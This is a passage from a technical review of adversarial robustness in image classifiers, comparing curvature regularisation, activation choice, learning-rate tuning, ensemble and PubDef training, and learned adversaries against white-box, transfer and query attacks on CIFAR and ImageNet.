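| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before fine-tuning, PGD did far more damage than FGSM because the gradient kept changing as the image changed. Afterwards the loss was nearly linear, and one step did almost as much damage as 20. Low curvature thus makes the strongest attack easier to find but reduces the damage it can do.

Adversarial training changes many things at once, so the fall in curvature might have been a side effect. To test this, the researchers trained for low curvature directly, with a method they call CURE (curvature regularisation). It penalises the change in the gradient between the image and a nearby point:

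$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x_i+hz_i,y_i)-\nabla_xL(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, h is the distance to the nearby point, and z is the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. The difference between the two gradients is approximately hHz, where H is the Hessian. If z were a random vector with standard normal entries, the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. Averaging over random directions would take many gradient computations per image, so CURE uses only the gradient's direction, where the loss tends to curve most.

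This penalty is zero for a straight slope, however steep. Because it compares gradients at two points a finite distance h apart, it also includes the effect of kinks between the small regions in which a ResNet-18 is linear.

CURE starts from a network with standard training and fine-tunes it for 20 epochs. Its penalty needs two gradient computations, while adversarial training needs around ten to produce each strong adversarial image. These are the CIFAR-10 results under a 20-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

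| Network and images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the benefit of adversarial training without training on any adversarial images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised accuracy against attacks with a budget of 12/255 from 0.9% to 28.4%, while adversarial training raised it to 33%.

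The researchers also checked for gradient masking. Running PGD on the WideResNet for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, left it at 44.5%. These figures are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, because AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, did not exist yet. The experiment also does not perfectly isolate the effect of curvature, since the penalty may have changed the size of the gradients and it lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. It is still the best evidence here that lowering a target's curvature can make it harder to attack, because the researchers deliberately changed the curvature and then attacked the resulting network.

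This protection extends to transfer attacks. If the WideResNet's true robust accuracy is near 41%, no transfer attack with the same perturbation budget can reduce its accuracy below that, however smooth the surrogate is, whereas a standard network has no such lower bound.

### Activation functions

The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, also affects a network's curvature. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show this for a network with one hidden layer and a single output score, $f(x)=w_2^\top\sigma(W_1x)$, where σ is the activation function. Its Hessian with respect to the image is

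$$\nabla_x^2f(x)=W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1,$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With a single input, a single hidden unit and weights of 3 and 1, the second derivative of the score is 9σ″. The activation SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, has a largest second derivative of 0.5, so the score's can reach 4.5. LiSHT, $x\tanh x$, has a largest second derivative of 2, which allows 18.

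Singla and colleagues apply the CURE bound to the score instead of the loss. This avoids the problem in the two-class example, because tripling the score also triples its gradient, its curvature and the change in score needed to cause an error, so the bound stays the same.

They then adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with different activations. The more curved activations did produce larger eigenvalues in the input Hessian. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255, from the most curved activation to the least. "Best checkpoint" means the saved copy that did best on a separate validation set.

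| Activation | CIFAR-10 training images | CIFAR-10 test images | CIFAR-10 test, best checkpoint | CIFAR-100 test images | CIFAR-100 test, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 18.6% | 22.5% |
| GELU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Mish | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

Lower curvature mostly stopped the networks from memorising how to resist attacks on their own training images. It hardly changed robustness on new CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it improved robustness by almost 6 points at the end of training. Stopping at the best checkpoint shrinks that gain and leaves GELU slightly ahead of the two activation functions with lower curvature.

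Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied activation curvature over a much wider range. One family of activations they used is $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, whose largest second derivative is α/2. It equals SiLU when α is 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three forms of adversarial training and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robustness peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell outside that range. They suggest that an activation with less curvature makes the network too close to linear to fit the task well.

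All the smooth activations that Singla and colleagues tested have a largest second derivative of 2 or less. Yu and colleagues found that more curvature helped in that range, which is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-100 column. But the activations in the earlier study also differ in shape. Unlike the others, LiSHT gives the same output for x and −x, so its poor results may have little to do with curvature.

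The peak between 4 and 10 is also approximate, because Yu and colleagues trained one network per setting. To explain the peak, they measured the Hessian with respect to the weights, which relates to weight sharpness, and found it smallest in the same range. They do not show that input curvature is lowest there. Their result is still evidence against the idea that less curvature is always better, at least for adversarially trained networks.

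### The case for a more curved target

Zimmer and Karame use four premises to argue that curvature has opposite effects on two kinds of attacker who can't see the target's parameters.

1. A lower learning rate leads training to weights where the training loss is sharper.
2. Greater weight sharpness comes with greater input curvature.
3. Attacks computed on a typical, fairly smooth surrogate transfer less well to a target with more input curvature.
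4. A target with more input curvature has adversarial images closer to the original, which makes query attacks easier.

To test the prediction, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 15 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.4. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with various architectures and searched for images in flat regions of high loss on all of them. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255 and used 1,000 test images. Each result is the average of three runs.

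| Learning rate | No attack | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.004 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0.00 to 0.48, but halved accuracy under the query attack and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. The gain under the transfer attack is far too large to be due to chance.

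Small differences in the last column mean little. Four separate experiments include the same default settings (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128 images), and accuracy under query attack with those settings was 0.26, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.34. The fall to 0.13 is clearly larger than this spread, but the steps between 0.01 and 0.001 are not.

The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet, where it was less favorable. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 0.11 to 0.20, but lowered accuracy under query attacks from 0.34 to 0.12 and clean accuracy from 0.69 to 0.47.

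### Does curvature explain the result?

The first two premises hold reasonably well for these networks. Zimmer and Karame computed the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian at 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell. But the general link between weight sharpness and input curvature is weaker than Zimmer and Karame suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM lowered input curvature much less than direct penalties did.

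The third premise is the weak one because it rests on the upper bound on transfer, which falls only if alignment drops enough to outweigh the extra curvature. Median alignment did fall towards 0 at low learning rates, but the proof doesn't use the measured values. The proof also depends on the largest alignment at any image, which may stay high even as the median drops to zero.

In the earlier numerical example of this bound, both curvatures start at 5. Even if the largest alignment falls from 0.25 to 0, the bound rises once the target's curvature exceeds about 11.5. A target that is less accurate on unaltered images probably also has a higher average loss, which raises the bound further. So the printed bound doesn't predict the experimental result, and it may well predict the reverse.

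The first-order formula does better because it makes the rise in the target's loss proportional to alignment. A transfer attack should therefore achieve little when alignment is near zero, whatever the target's curvature. On that reading, a low learning rate protects the target by making its gradients differ from the surrogates', and the increase in curvature is a by-product.

Changes to other training settings also suggest that curvature does not explain everything. When Zimmer and Karame kept the learning rate at 0.1 and cut weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000004, accuracy under transfer attacks rose from 0.00 to 0.41, but accuracy under query attacks barely moved, from 0.28 to 0.26. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the next lower and next higher weight decay settings gave 0.27 and 0.18 under transfer attacks. If extra curvature raised accuracy under transfer attacks and lowered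 it under query attacks, accuracy under query attacks should have fallen noticeably. However, they measured curvature only for different learning rates, so lower weight decay may not have increased it much.

Splitting the training data had a similar effect. Seven networks, each trained at the default rate on a separate random seventh of the data, averaged their scores to classify each image. Together they reached 0.63 under transfer attacks and 0.41 under query attacks, compared with 0.00 and 0.26 for a single default network. Their clean accuracy was 0.86. Resistance to transfer attacks can therefore increase without reducing resistance to query attacks.

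The search for the best compromise supports the same conclusion. An optimisation algorithm tried 100 combinations of settings, and the best single network it found had an accuracy of 0.87 on clean inputs, 0.51 under transfer attacks and 0.30 under query attacks. Its learning rate was 0.129, slightly above the default, but it had low weight decay and large batches, so a low learning rate is only one way to get the effect.

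### What the trade-off means for robustness

The fourth premise matters most for worst-case robustness. If extra curvature brings adversarial images closer, it helps every attacker who can find them, including one with white-box access. The low-rate network would then be less robust in the worst case, even though it would appear more robust against transfer attacks.

The measured accuracies don't show whether the low-rate network is more robust. Its accuracy of 0.13 under the query attack means its worst-case robust accuracy is at most 13%. The default network's is at most about 0%, because the transfer attack fooled it on nearly every image. These are only upper bounds, and a white-box attack on the low-rate network would probably leave much less than 13%. Standard networks usually fall to about 0% under PGD at this budget, as they did in the CURE experiments.

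The paper's formula counts images whose label stays the same under attack, whether or not that label was correct, so some of the 0.48 under transfer could be images that the network already misclassified. The cap of 13% still holds, because an image that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation also keeps its label under this one.

A company that keeps its parameters secret might still prefer the low-rate network. An attacker who can choose between these two attacks would reduce that network's accuracy to at most 13%, compared with nearly zero for the default network. But the low-rate network also loses 12 points of clean accuracy, and the attack results assume that the attacker's surrogates stay the same.

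Adversarial training defends better than tuning against both transfer and query attacks. Adversarially trained networks scored about 0.69 under transfer and 0.68 under queries, which is 0.18 and 0.38 higher than the best single network from the search. Their clean accuracy was only 0.01 lower. They also scored higher than each of the three kinds of tuned ensemble under both attacks. Zimmer and Karame argue for tuning mainly because it takes less compute. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per network, whereas the tuned settings need fewer epochs than ordinary training.

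This comparison is some evidence against the idea that a target needs high curvature to resist transfer. Adversarial training lowers curvature, yet the adversarially trained networks resisted transfer attacks better than any of the tuned ones. But the surrogates again had default training. Attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer much better to adversarially trained targets, so 0.69 is probably too optimistic about robustness to an attacker who knows about the defence.

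### Surrogates that match the target

The same doubt applies to the low learning rate. All ten surrogates used default settings, so the experiments don't include an attack in which both the surrogates and the target were trained at a low learning rate. An attacker who had read the paper would try this first. Most of the protection would disappear if low-rate networks have similar gradients to one another, but much of it might remain if each ends up with its own irregular loss.

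Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test with other training methods, including Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image. They trained VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked them from three ResNet-18 surrogates: one with standard training, one trained the same way as the target, and one trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks. The first row comes from their main comparison, which used a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the other rows seem to use the same budget.

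| Target's training | Alignment with the standard surrogate | Success, standard surrogate | Success, matching surrogate | Success, SAM and Jacobian surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 71.4% | 71.4% | 96.6% |
| Cutout | 0.135 | 76.3% | 79.1% | 97.0% |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 79.5% | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 69.3% | 54.4% | 94.5% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 72.3% | 46.7% | 96.9% |
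| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 0.131 | 51.3% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | not given | 22.5% | 69.6% | 47.1% |

Training the surrogate the same way as the target made the attack much more effective against both adversarially trained targets, but much less effective against targets trained with CutMix, Mixup or label smoothing, which generally produce poor surrogates. These results therefore don't predict what would happen if the surrogate and target were both trained with a low learning rate.

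The results show that defenders should plan for stronger attackers than those with only default surrogates. The smoother surrogate, trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation, outperformed the standard one against every target, including those trained very differently from it. It might also do better against a low-rate target.

The table also counts against the explanation based on alignment. The label-smoothed target had a tenth of the standard target's alignment with the standard surrogate, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often against it. Low alignment therefore doesn't guarantee protection, and the near-zero median that Zimmer and Karame measured may not fully explain their result. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues, like Zimmer and Karame, compared gradients on unaltered images. An iterative attack soon changes those images, and the two networks' gradients may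 agree better at its later steps.

The adversarially trained targets show the opposite pattern. The one with the smaller training budget was almost as well aligned with the standard surrogate as the standard target was, but attacks succeeded against it only 51.3% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the standard target. Something other than alignment must have protected it, and the obvious candidates are a flatter loss or a larger margin before misclassification. Among these targets, the ones whose training is known to lower curvature were harder to fool with attacks from a standard surrogate, although label smoothing, which also makes networks smoother, gave no such benefit.

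### Is a SAM-trained network more robust?

SAM makes networks better surrogates by lowering weight sharpness, and it also slightly lowers input curvature. If the CURE argument applied fully, SAM should also make those networks harder to attack.

The transfer results suggest that SAM provides very little protection at the usual budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD at that budget on a SAM-trained ResNet-18, and the images fooled a DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time. PGD raises the loss of the surrogate, here the SAM-trained network, so it almost certainly fooled that network about as often. That would put the network's worst-case robust accuracy near zero, whereas CURE left a ResNet-18 with 36.3% accuracy under PGD at the same budget.

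The same reasoning applies to the surrogate that combined SAM with Jacobian regularisation, whose attacks fooled the DenseNet-121 on 99.8% of images. Zhang and colleagues kept their penalties weak enough for clean accuracy to stay above 90%, while the clean accuracy of CURE's ResNet-18 fell to 81.2%. Apparently, mild smoothing makes a network a much better surrogate but is far too weak to protect it from white-box attacks at 8/255. It may still help against smaller perturbations, but these figures don't cover those.

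High learning rates also lead to flatter weights, and they offered no more protection. In the experiments by Zimmer and Karame, every ResNet-18 trained at a rate of 0.02 or more had an accuracy of 0.00 under the transfer attack.

SAM could even make a network more exposed to transfer attacks. Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, so if SAM aligns a surrogate's gradients with those of standard networks, it also does so when the SAM-trained network is the target. Alignment between a ResNet-18 and a standard VGG16 was 0.141 when the ResNet-18 had standard training and 0.196 when it was trained with SAM. If the two ResNet-18s had gradients of the same size, an attack from the VGG16 would, to first order, raise the loss of the SAM-trained one 39% more. SAM would have to shrink the gradients by 28% to cancel that increase. Zhang and colleagues did not include a SAM-trained network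 among their targets, so their results don't show whether SAM shrinks the gradients enough.

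## Training targets against transferred attacks

A defender who knows which attacks transfer can add them to the target's training data. This changes the target's weights, so it could improve worst-case robustness. Networks trained this way resist transfer attacks much better, even attacks made with surrogates that weren't used in training. But networks trained with either of the two best-known methods still misclassify most or all images under white-box attacks.

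### How single-step training fails

Running PGD at every training step takes a lot of computation, so early adversarial training on ImageNet used a single gradient step instead. One Inception-v3 network was trained this way on images made with Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Under white-box Step-LL attacks with a budget of 16/256, its accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 30.4% after standard training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that much of this gain was illusory.

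Training lowers the loss on the images that the attack produces. The loss may become low everywhere within the budget, which is real robustness, or it may become so irregular near each image that a single gradient step no longer leads to high loss, which is a form of gradient masking. Both outcomes can give the same low training loss.

Several measurements pointed to the second outcome:

- On a standard Inception-v3, Step-LL reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On the adversarially trained one, it reached 7%.
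- The average gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat.
- Taking a small random step before the gradient step, to get away from the irregular region, lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%.
- Step-LL images computed on a standard Inception-v4 left 63.7% accuracy, so they did more damage than images computed on the target itself. This is one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

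### Ensemble adversarial training

The remedy that Tramèr and colleagues proposed is to compute some of the training images on other networks.

1. Take several trained networks and keep their weights fixed.
2. For each batch, choose either one of them or the network in training.
3. Compute Step-LL versions of half the images on the chosen network.
4. Update the network in training on the altered and unaltered images together.

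An adversarial image computed on a fixed network stays the same when the target's weights change, so training can lower the target's loss on that image only by making the target classify it better.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 16/256. The transfer column gives accuracy under the most damaging of 20 attacks, which were generated from three networks left out of training, both separately and together.

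| Inception-v3 training | No attack | Transfer | White-box, one step | White-box, random start and one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 48.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Single-step adversarial | 78.0% | 59.2% | 73.4% | 35.2% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4% | 66.0% | 70.0% | about 35% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8% | 66.6% | 56.7% | about 35% |

Ensemble training raised accuracy against transferred attacks by about 7 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2. Adding a third fixed network raised accuracy against these attacks by only 0.6 points, so Tramèr and colleagues credit most of the gain to using fixed networks, not to their variety. With a larger network, Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble training raised accuracy against transferred attacks from 65.5% to 73.0%.

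The white-box figures of about 35% are based on a statement that the ensemble-trained networks had error rates similar to the single-step network's. These figures probably make the defence look stronger than it is, because the attack computes only one gradient. On handwritten digits, a network trained on random-start FGSM images scored over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

The gain therefore applies to an attacker who can see neither the target's gradients nor its responses to queries. It also depends on the surrogates and attacks available in 2017, and newer attacks transfer much better. The three surrogates were all Inception or ResNet CNNs, and the strongest of the 20 attacks were one-step FGSM attacks.

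In a competition that year, a defence's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. Attackers submitted altered images without querying the defences. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 came first of 70 defences in the first round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. A different defence won the final with the same average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network. Its accuracy never fell below 53.6%, even though that network's weights were public by then and some attacks used them.

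### A game against public surrogates

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend against a more limited attacker, who downloads a public network, runs a known attack on it and sends the result to the target. This attacker can't train a surrogate or improve an image by repeatedly querying the target. They assume the defender keeps the weights secret and blocks query attacks by other means.

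Sitawarin and colleagues treat defense against transferred attacks as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. In each move, the attacker chooses a public network and an attack algorithm. With 24 networks and 11 algorithms, there are 264 possible moves.

In a simple version, the defender trains one network against each attack and picks among them at random. Suppose there are two attacks, and each network scores 95% against the attack it was trained on and 50% against the other. Picking each network half the time gives an average of 72.5% against either attack. Sitawarin and colleagues worked out a real case with four public networks and PGD, where the best random strategies scored 73.0%.

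Training a single network against all four attacks worked better. Writing $x_i'$ for the image that attack i produces and $\pi_i$ for the weight on that attack, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i\pi_iL(\theta,x_i',y)\Big].$$

With equal weights, the network scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four attacks. This objective sums the loss over a short list of perturbed images, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the maximum loss over every permitted perturbation. The defender can generate the listed images before training, which roughly halves the computation for a 50-epoch run. But the objective does not account for other permitted perturbations.

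The defender also has to choose which public networks to train against. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a network was trained mattered most, so they sorted the 24 networks into four groups: standard training, adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, adversarial training with $\ell_2$ perturbations, and training to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur. PubDef takes one network from each group, preferring the most robust ones. If another network in the group produces stronger attacks on the finished target, the defender swaps it in and trains again. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had no $\ell_2$ group, leaving three source networks.

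These are the results on unaltered images and under the most damaging of the 264 transfer attacks. "Best adversarially trained" is the most robust RobustBench model with the same architecture.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, transfer | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, transfer | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
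| Best adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef beats adversarial training by 18 to 27 points against this attacker, and its clean accuracy is much better. The ImageNet figure comes from the best of six ways of setting the weights $\pi_i$, whose results ranged from 57.3% to 63.0%.

In the transfer columns, the attacker uses the same network and algorithm for every photograph. An attacker who sent several versions of each photograph could do better, as happened in the repeated attempts with NAT. But an attack on four public networks at once was no stronger, leaving accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.7%.

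### Unfamiliar surrogates

PubDef trains only on PGD images from three or four networks, so its training leaves out nearly all of the 264 attacks. The public networks include CNNs, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.3% against the attacks used in training to 88.6% against the worst of the others. It fell from 52.6% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.6% to 63.0% on ImageNet. Robustness carried over well to architectures and algorithms not used in training.

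It carried over less well to surrogates with an unfamiliar kind of training. Sitawarin and colleagues left out one group at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Group left out | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Standard | 83.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 80.6% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 60.1% |
| Corruption-robust | 56.9% |

The most damaging attack always came from the group left out of training. Without the $\ell_2$ or the corruption-robust source, PubDef did worse than the best adversarially trained network, at 68.8%. PubDef's good results on "unseen" surrogates thus depend on training against a similar one. If someone published a network trained in a new way, PubDef might lose much of its advantage until the defender retrained it.

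The choice of source networks also matters. On CIFAR-10, choosing one source per group at random gave an average of 77.3%, 11 points below the default. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results are slightly optimistic because the swapping step also used attacks from the public networks that later served as the test. This does not affect the CIFAR-10 results, since no swap took place there.

### Attackers outside the game

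Training on transferred attacks greatly improved PubDef's accuracy against them, but white-box PGD still reduces its accuracy to 0%. The low learning rates that Zimmer and Karame tested also helped against transferred attacks without giving protection in the worst case.

Query attacks fall between the two. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square Attack, with and without a separate defence that adds random noise to each query.

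| Training | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | No attack, with noise | 1,000 queries, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.6% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Best adversarially trained | 77.9% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 55.2% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

Without noise, PubDef offers little protection against an attack that uses 1,000 queries. With noise, it does about as well as adversarial training and is still 4 points more accurate on unaltered images. Most of the improvement comes from the noise, which also raises the standard network's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%. An attacker might partly overcome the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers.

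Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could bypass the defence by training a private surrogate, perhaps with labels from the target, but they did not test this. An obvious surrogate to test is one trained with PubDef itself, since matching the surrogate's training to the target's made attacks far more effective against adversarially trained networks.

Training for worst-case robustness protects against transferred attacks more dependably than the reverse, since a network that resists every perturbation within a given budget also resists transfer and query attacks within that budget. Consistent with this, *RobustBlack* (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on eight ImageNet defences and found that even advanced attacks had limited success against networks with simple adversarial training. Networks built to withstand strong white-box attacks such as AutoAttack also resisted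 black-box attacks better. Attack success depended heavily on how closely the surrogate's robustness matched the target's, as it did in the tests by Awad and colleagues.

### Ensembles with different weaknesses

Another way to use knowledge of transfer is to combine networks that the same perturbation is unlikely to fool together. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, a method that trains the members of an ensemble to assign different probabilities to the wrong labels. Given a photograph of a cat, for example, one member might give "dog" the second-highest probability, while another gives it to "truck". A perturbation that pushes the first member towards "dog" may then have little effect on the second.

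ADP subtracts a bonus from the members' ordinary training loss,

$$\alpha H+\beta\log D,$$

where H is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction and D is its diversity. D is largest when the members' probabilities for the wrong labels, treated as vectors, are at right angles. The constants α and β set the strength of each term.

A white-box attacker can treat the ensemble as one large network and follow its gradient, because the ensemble combines its members by a fixed rule. The attacker therefore doesn't need attacks to transfer between members. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence, that broke ADP. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), ADP's inventors also had not tested ADP against that paper's adaptive black-box attack, which relies on a surrogate made to imitate the defence.

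DVERGE, from 2020, trains each member on adversarial images computed on the others and also pushes their internal features apart. TRS, from 2021, works on the gradients directly. In outline, with $g_i$ for member i's input gradient and $a_{ij}$ for the alignment between members i and j, it minimises

$$\sum_iL_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i<j}|a_{ij}|+\lambda_2\sum_i\|g_i\|_2.$$

The second term makes the gradients less parallel, and the third makes each member smoother. The bounds on transfer motivate both terms, and an example with two networks shows why neither is enough on its own.

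Suppose an attacker can change an image in two directions, by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, with an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1. Each network makes an error once its loss rises by 0.8. The attacker takes a full step along the first network's gradient, so $\delta_1=1$ and $\delta_2=0$.

| Gradients | Rise in first loss | Rise in second loss | Result of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no curvature | $\delta_1=1$ | $\delta_1=1$ | Fools both |
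| At right angles, no curvature | $\delta_1=1$ | $\delta_2=0$ | Fools only the first |
| At right angles, curvature 2 | $\delta_1+\delta_2^2=1$ | $\delta_2+\delta_1^2=1$ | Fools both |

In the first row, the gradients are parallel, so low curvature doesn't help. In the third row, the gradients are at right angles at the original image, but the attack still transfers because the second network's gradient changes along the step. Curvature therefore makes gradient alignment at the original image a poor predictor of what happens further away.

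In the second row, no perturbation within the budget fools both networks. A perturbation of length 0.8 is enough to fool either network alone, but fooling both takes a length of 1.13, with $\delta_1=\delta_2=0.8$. If the ensemble errs only when both members do, diversity improves worst-case robustness to a limited extent, making the shortest harmful perturbation about 41% longer.

In their original tests, DVERGE and TRS resisted transfer attacks better than ensemble adversarial training and single adversarially trained networks. Sitawarin and colleagues obtained much less favourable results with their 264 attacks on CIFAR-10:

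| Defence | Clean accuracy | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Best single adversarially trained network | 85.3% | 68.8% |

These attacks come from public networks outside the ensemble, whereas DVERGE and TRS reduce transfer between its members. To test whether this mismatch explains the poor results, Sitawarin and colleagues applied the TRS penalties between one new network and a set of fixed public ones. Accuracy under the worst attack rose from 30.1% to 49.9%, so making the network's gradients differ from those of the attacker's surrogates helps. PubDef, which trains directly on the attacks, reached 88.6%.

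On CIFAR-100, TRS with adversarial training beat the best single adversarially trained network against transferred attacks, 39.1% to 32.8%, but its clean accuracy was 5 points lower. All these figures are for attackers who could use only public surrogate models.

### Training with a learned adversary

A defender can also train a second network to produce the attacks. Fixed surrogates give the same images throughout training, while a learned adversary changes along with the target. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, trained an adversary T that turns any image into a perturbed one. Training alternates between the two networks to solve

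$$\min_\theta\;\max_T\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,T(x),y)-\lambda\|T(x)-x\|_2^2\big].$$

The adversary gains from raising the target's loss and pays for the distance it moves each image. A lower λ makes larger changes cheaper.

PGD perturbs each image separately, so it can move images farther than necessary. Suppose images A and B have the same label, and PGD moves A to a harmful image near B and B to one near A. Swapping the two destinations would shorten the moves without changing the total loss. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that an optimal adversary's moves can never be shortened this way. They build this property into their adversary by making T the gradient of a convex function.

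The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under white-box attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

| Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 14.8% | 0.2% | not given |
| Standard adversarial | 90.1% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 659 s |
| Learned adversary, ordinary network | 89.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 11,051 s |
| Learned adversary, convex design | 91.4% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 4,037 s |

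Under AutoAttack, the convex design scored 7.4 points higher than standard adversarial training. The gain holds even when the attacker has the target's weights, unlike the gains from ensemble adversarial training and PubDef. This is possible because the learned adversary trains against the target's current loss rather than a fixed surrogate's. The improvement also extends to attacks not used in training, since AutoAttack includes methods very different from the learned adversary.

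A learned adversary also has to be strong. The ordinary network was learned, but it did worse than PGD training. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues restricted the convex design to fewer directions of change, accuracy under PGD fell from 58.1% to 47.6%. They also prove that, for losses convex in the target's weights, training can end further from the optimum by as much as the adversary's average shortfall. Neural networks don't meet that condition, but the experiments are consistent with this result.

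The convex design took six times as long to train as standard adversarial training, and the standard method got no extra compute in the comparison. Compute alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because two other methods took over 6,000 seconds each and reached only 49.6% and 50.4% under AutoAttack. None of the methods used the extra techniques that the most robust published networks use.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested whether the learned attack transfers by training an adversary against one ResNet-18 and applying its images to four other ResNet-18s and four vision transformers. The original network kept 74.3% accuracy, while the other ResNets fell to 42.3–52.5% and the transformers to 49.4–57.3%. The attack therefore transfers to architectures it was not trained against. The experiment does not show whether the defence would work as well on a transformer, or whether the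 defended ResNet would withstand attacks computed on the other eight networks.
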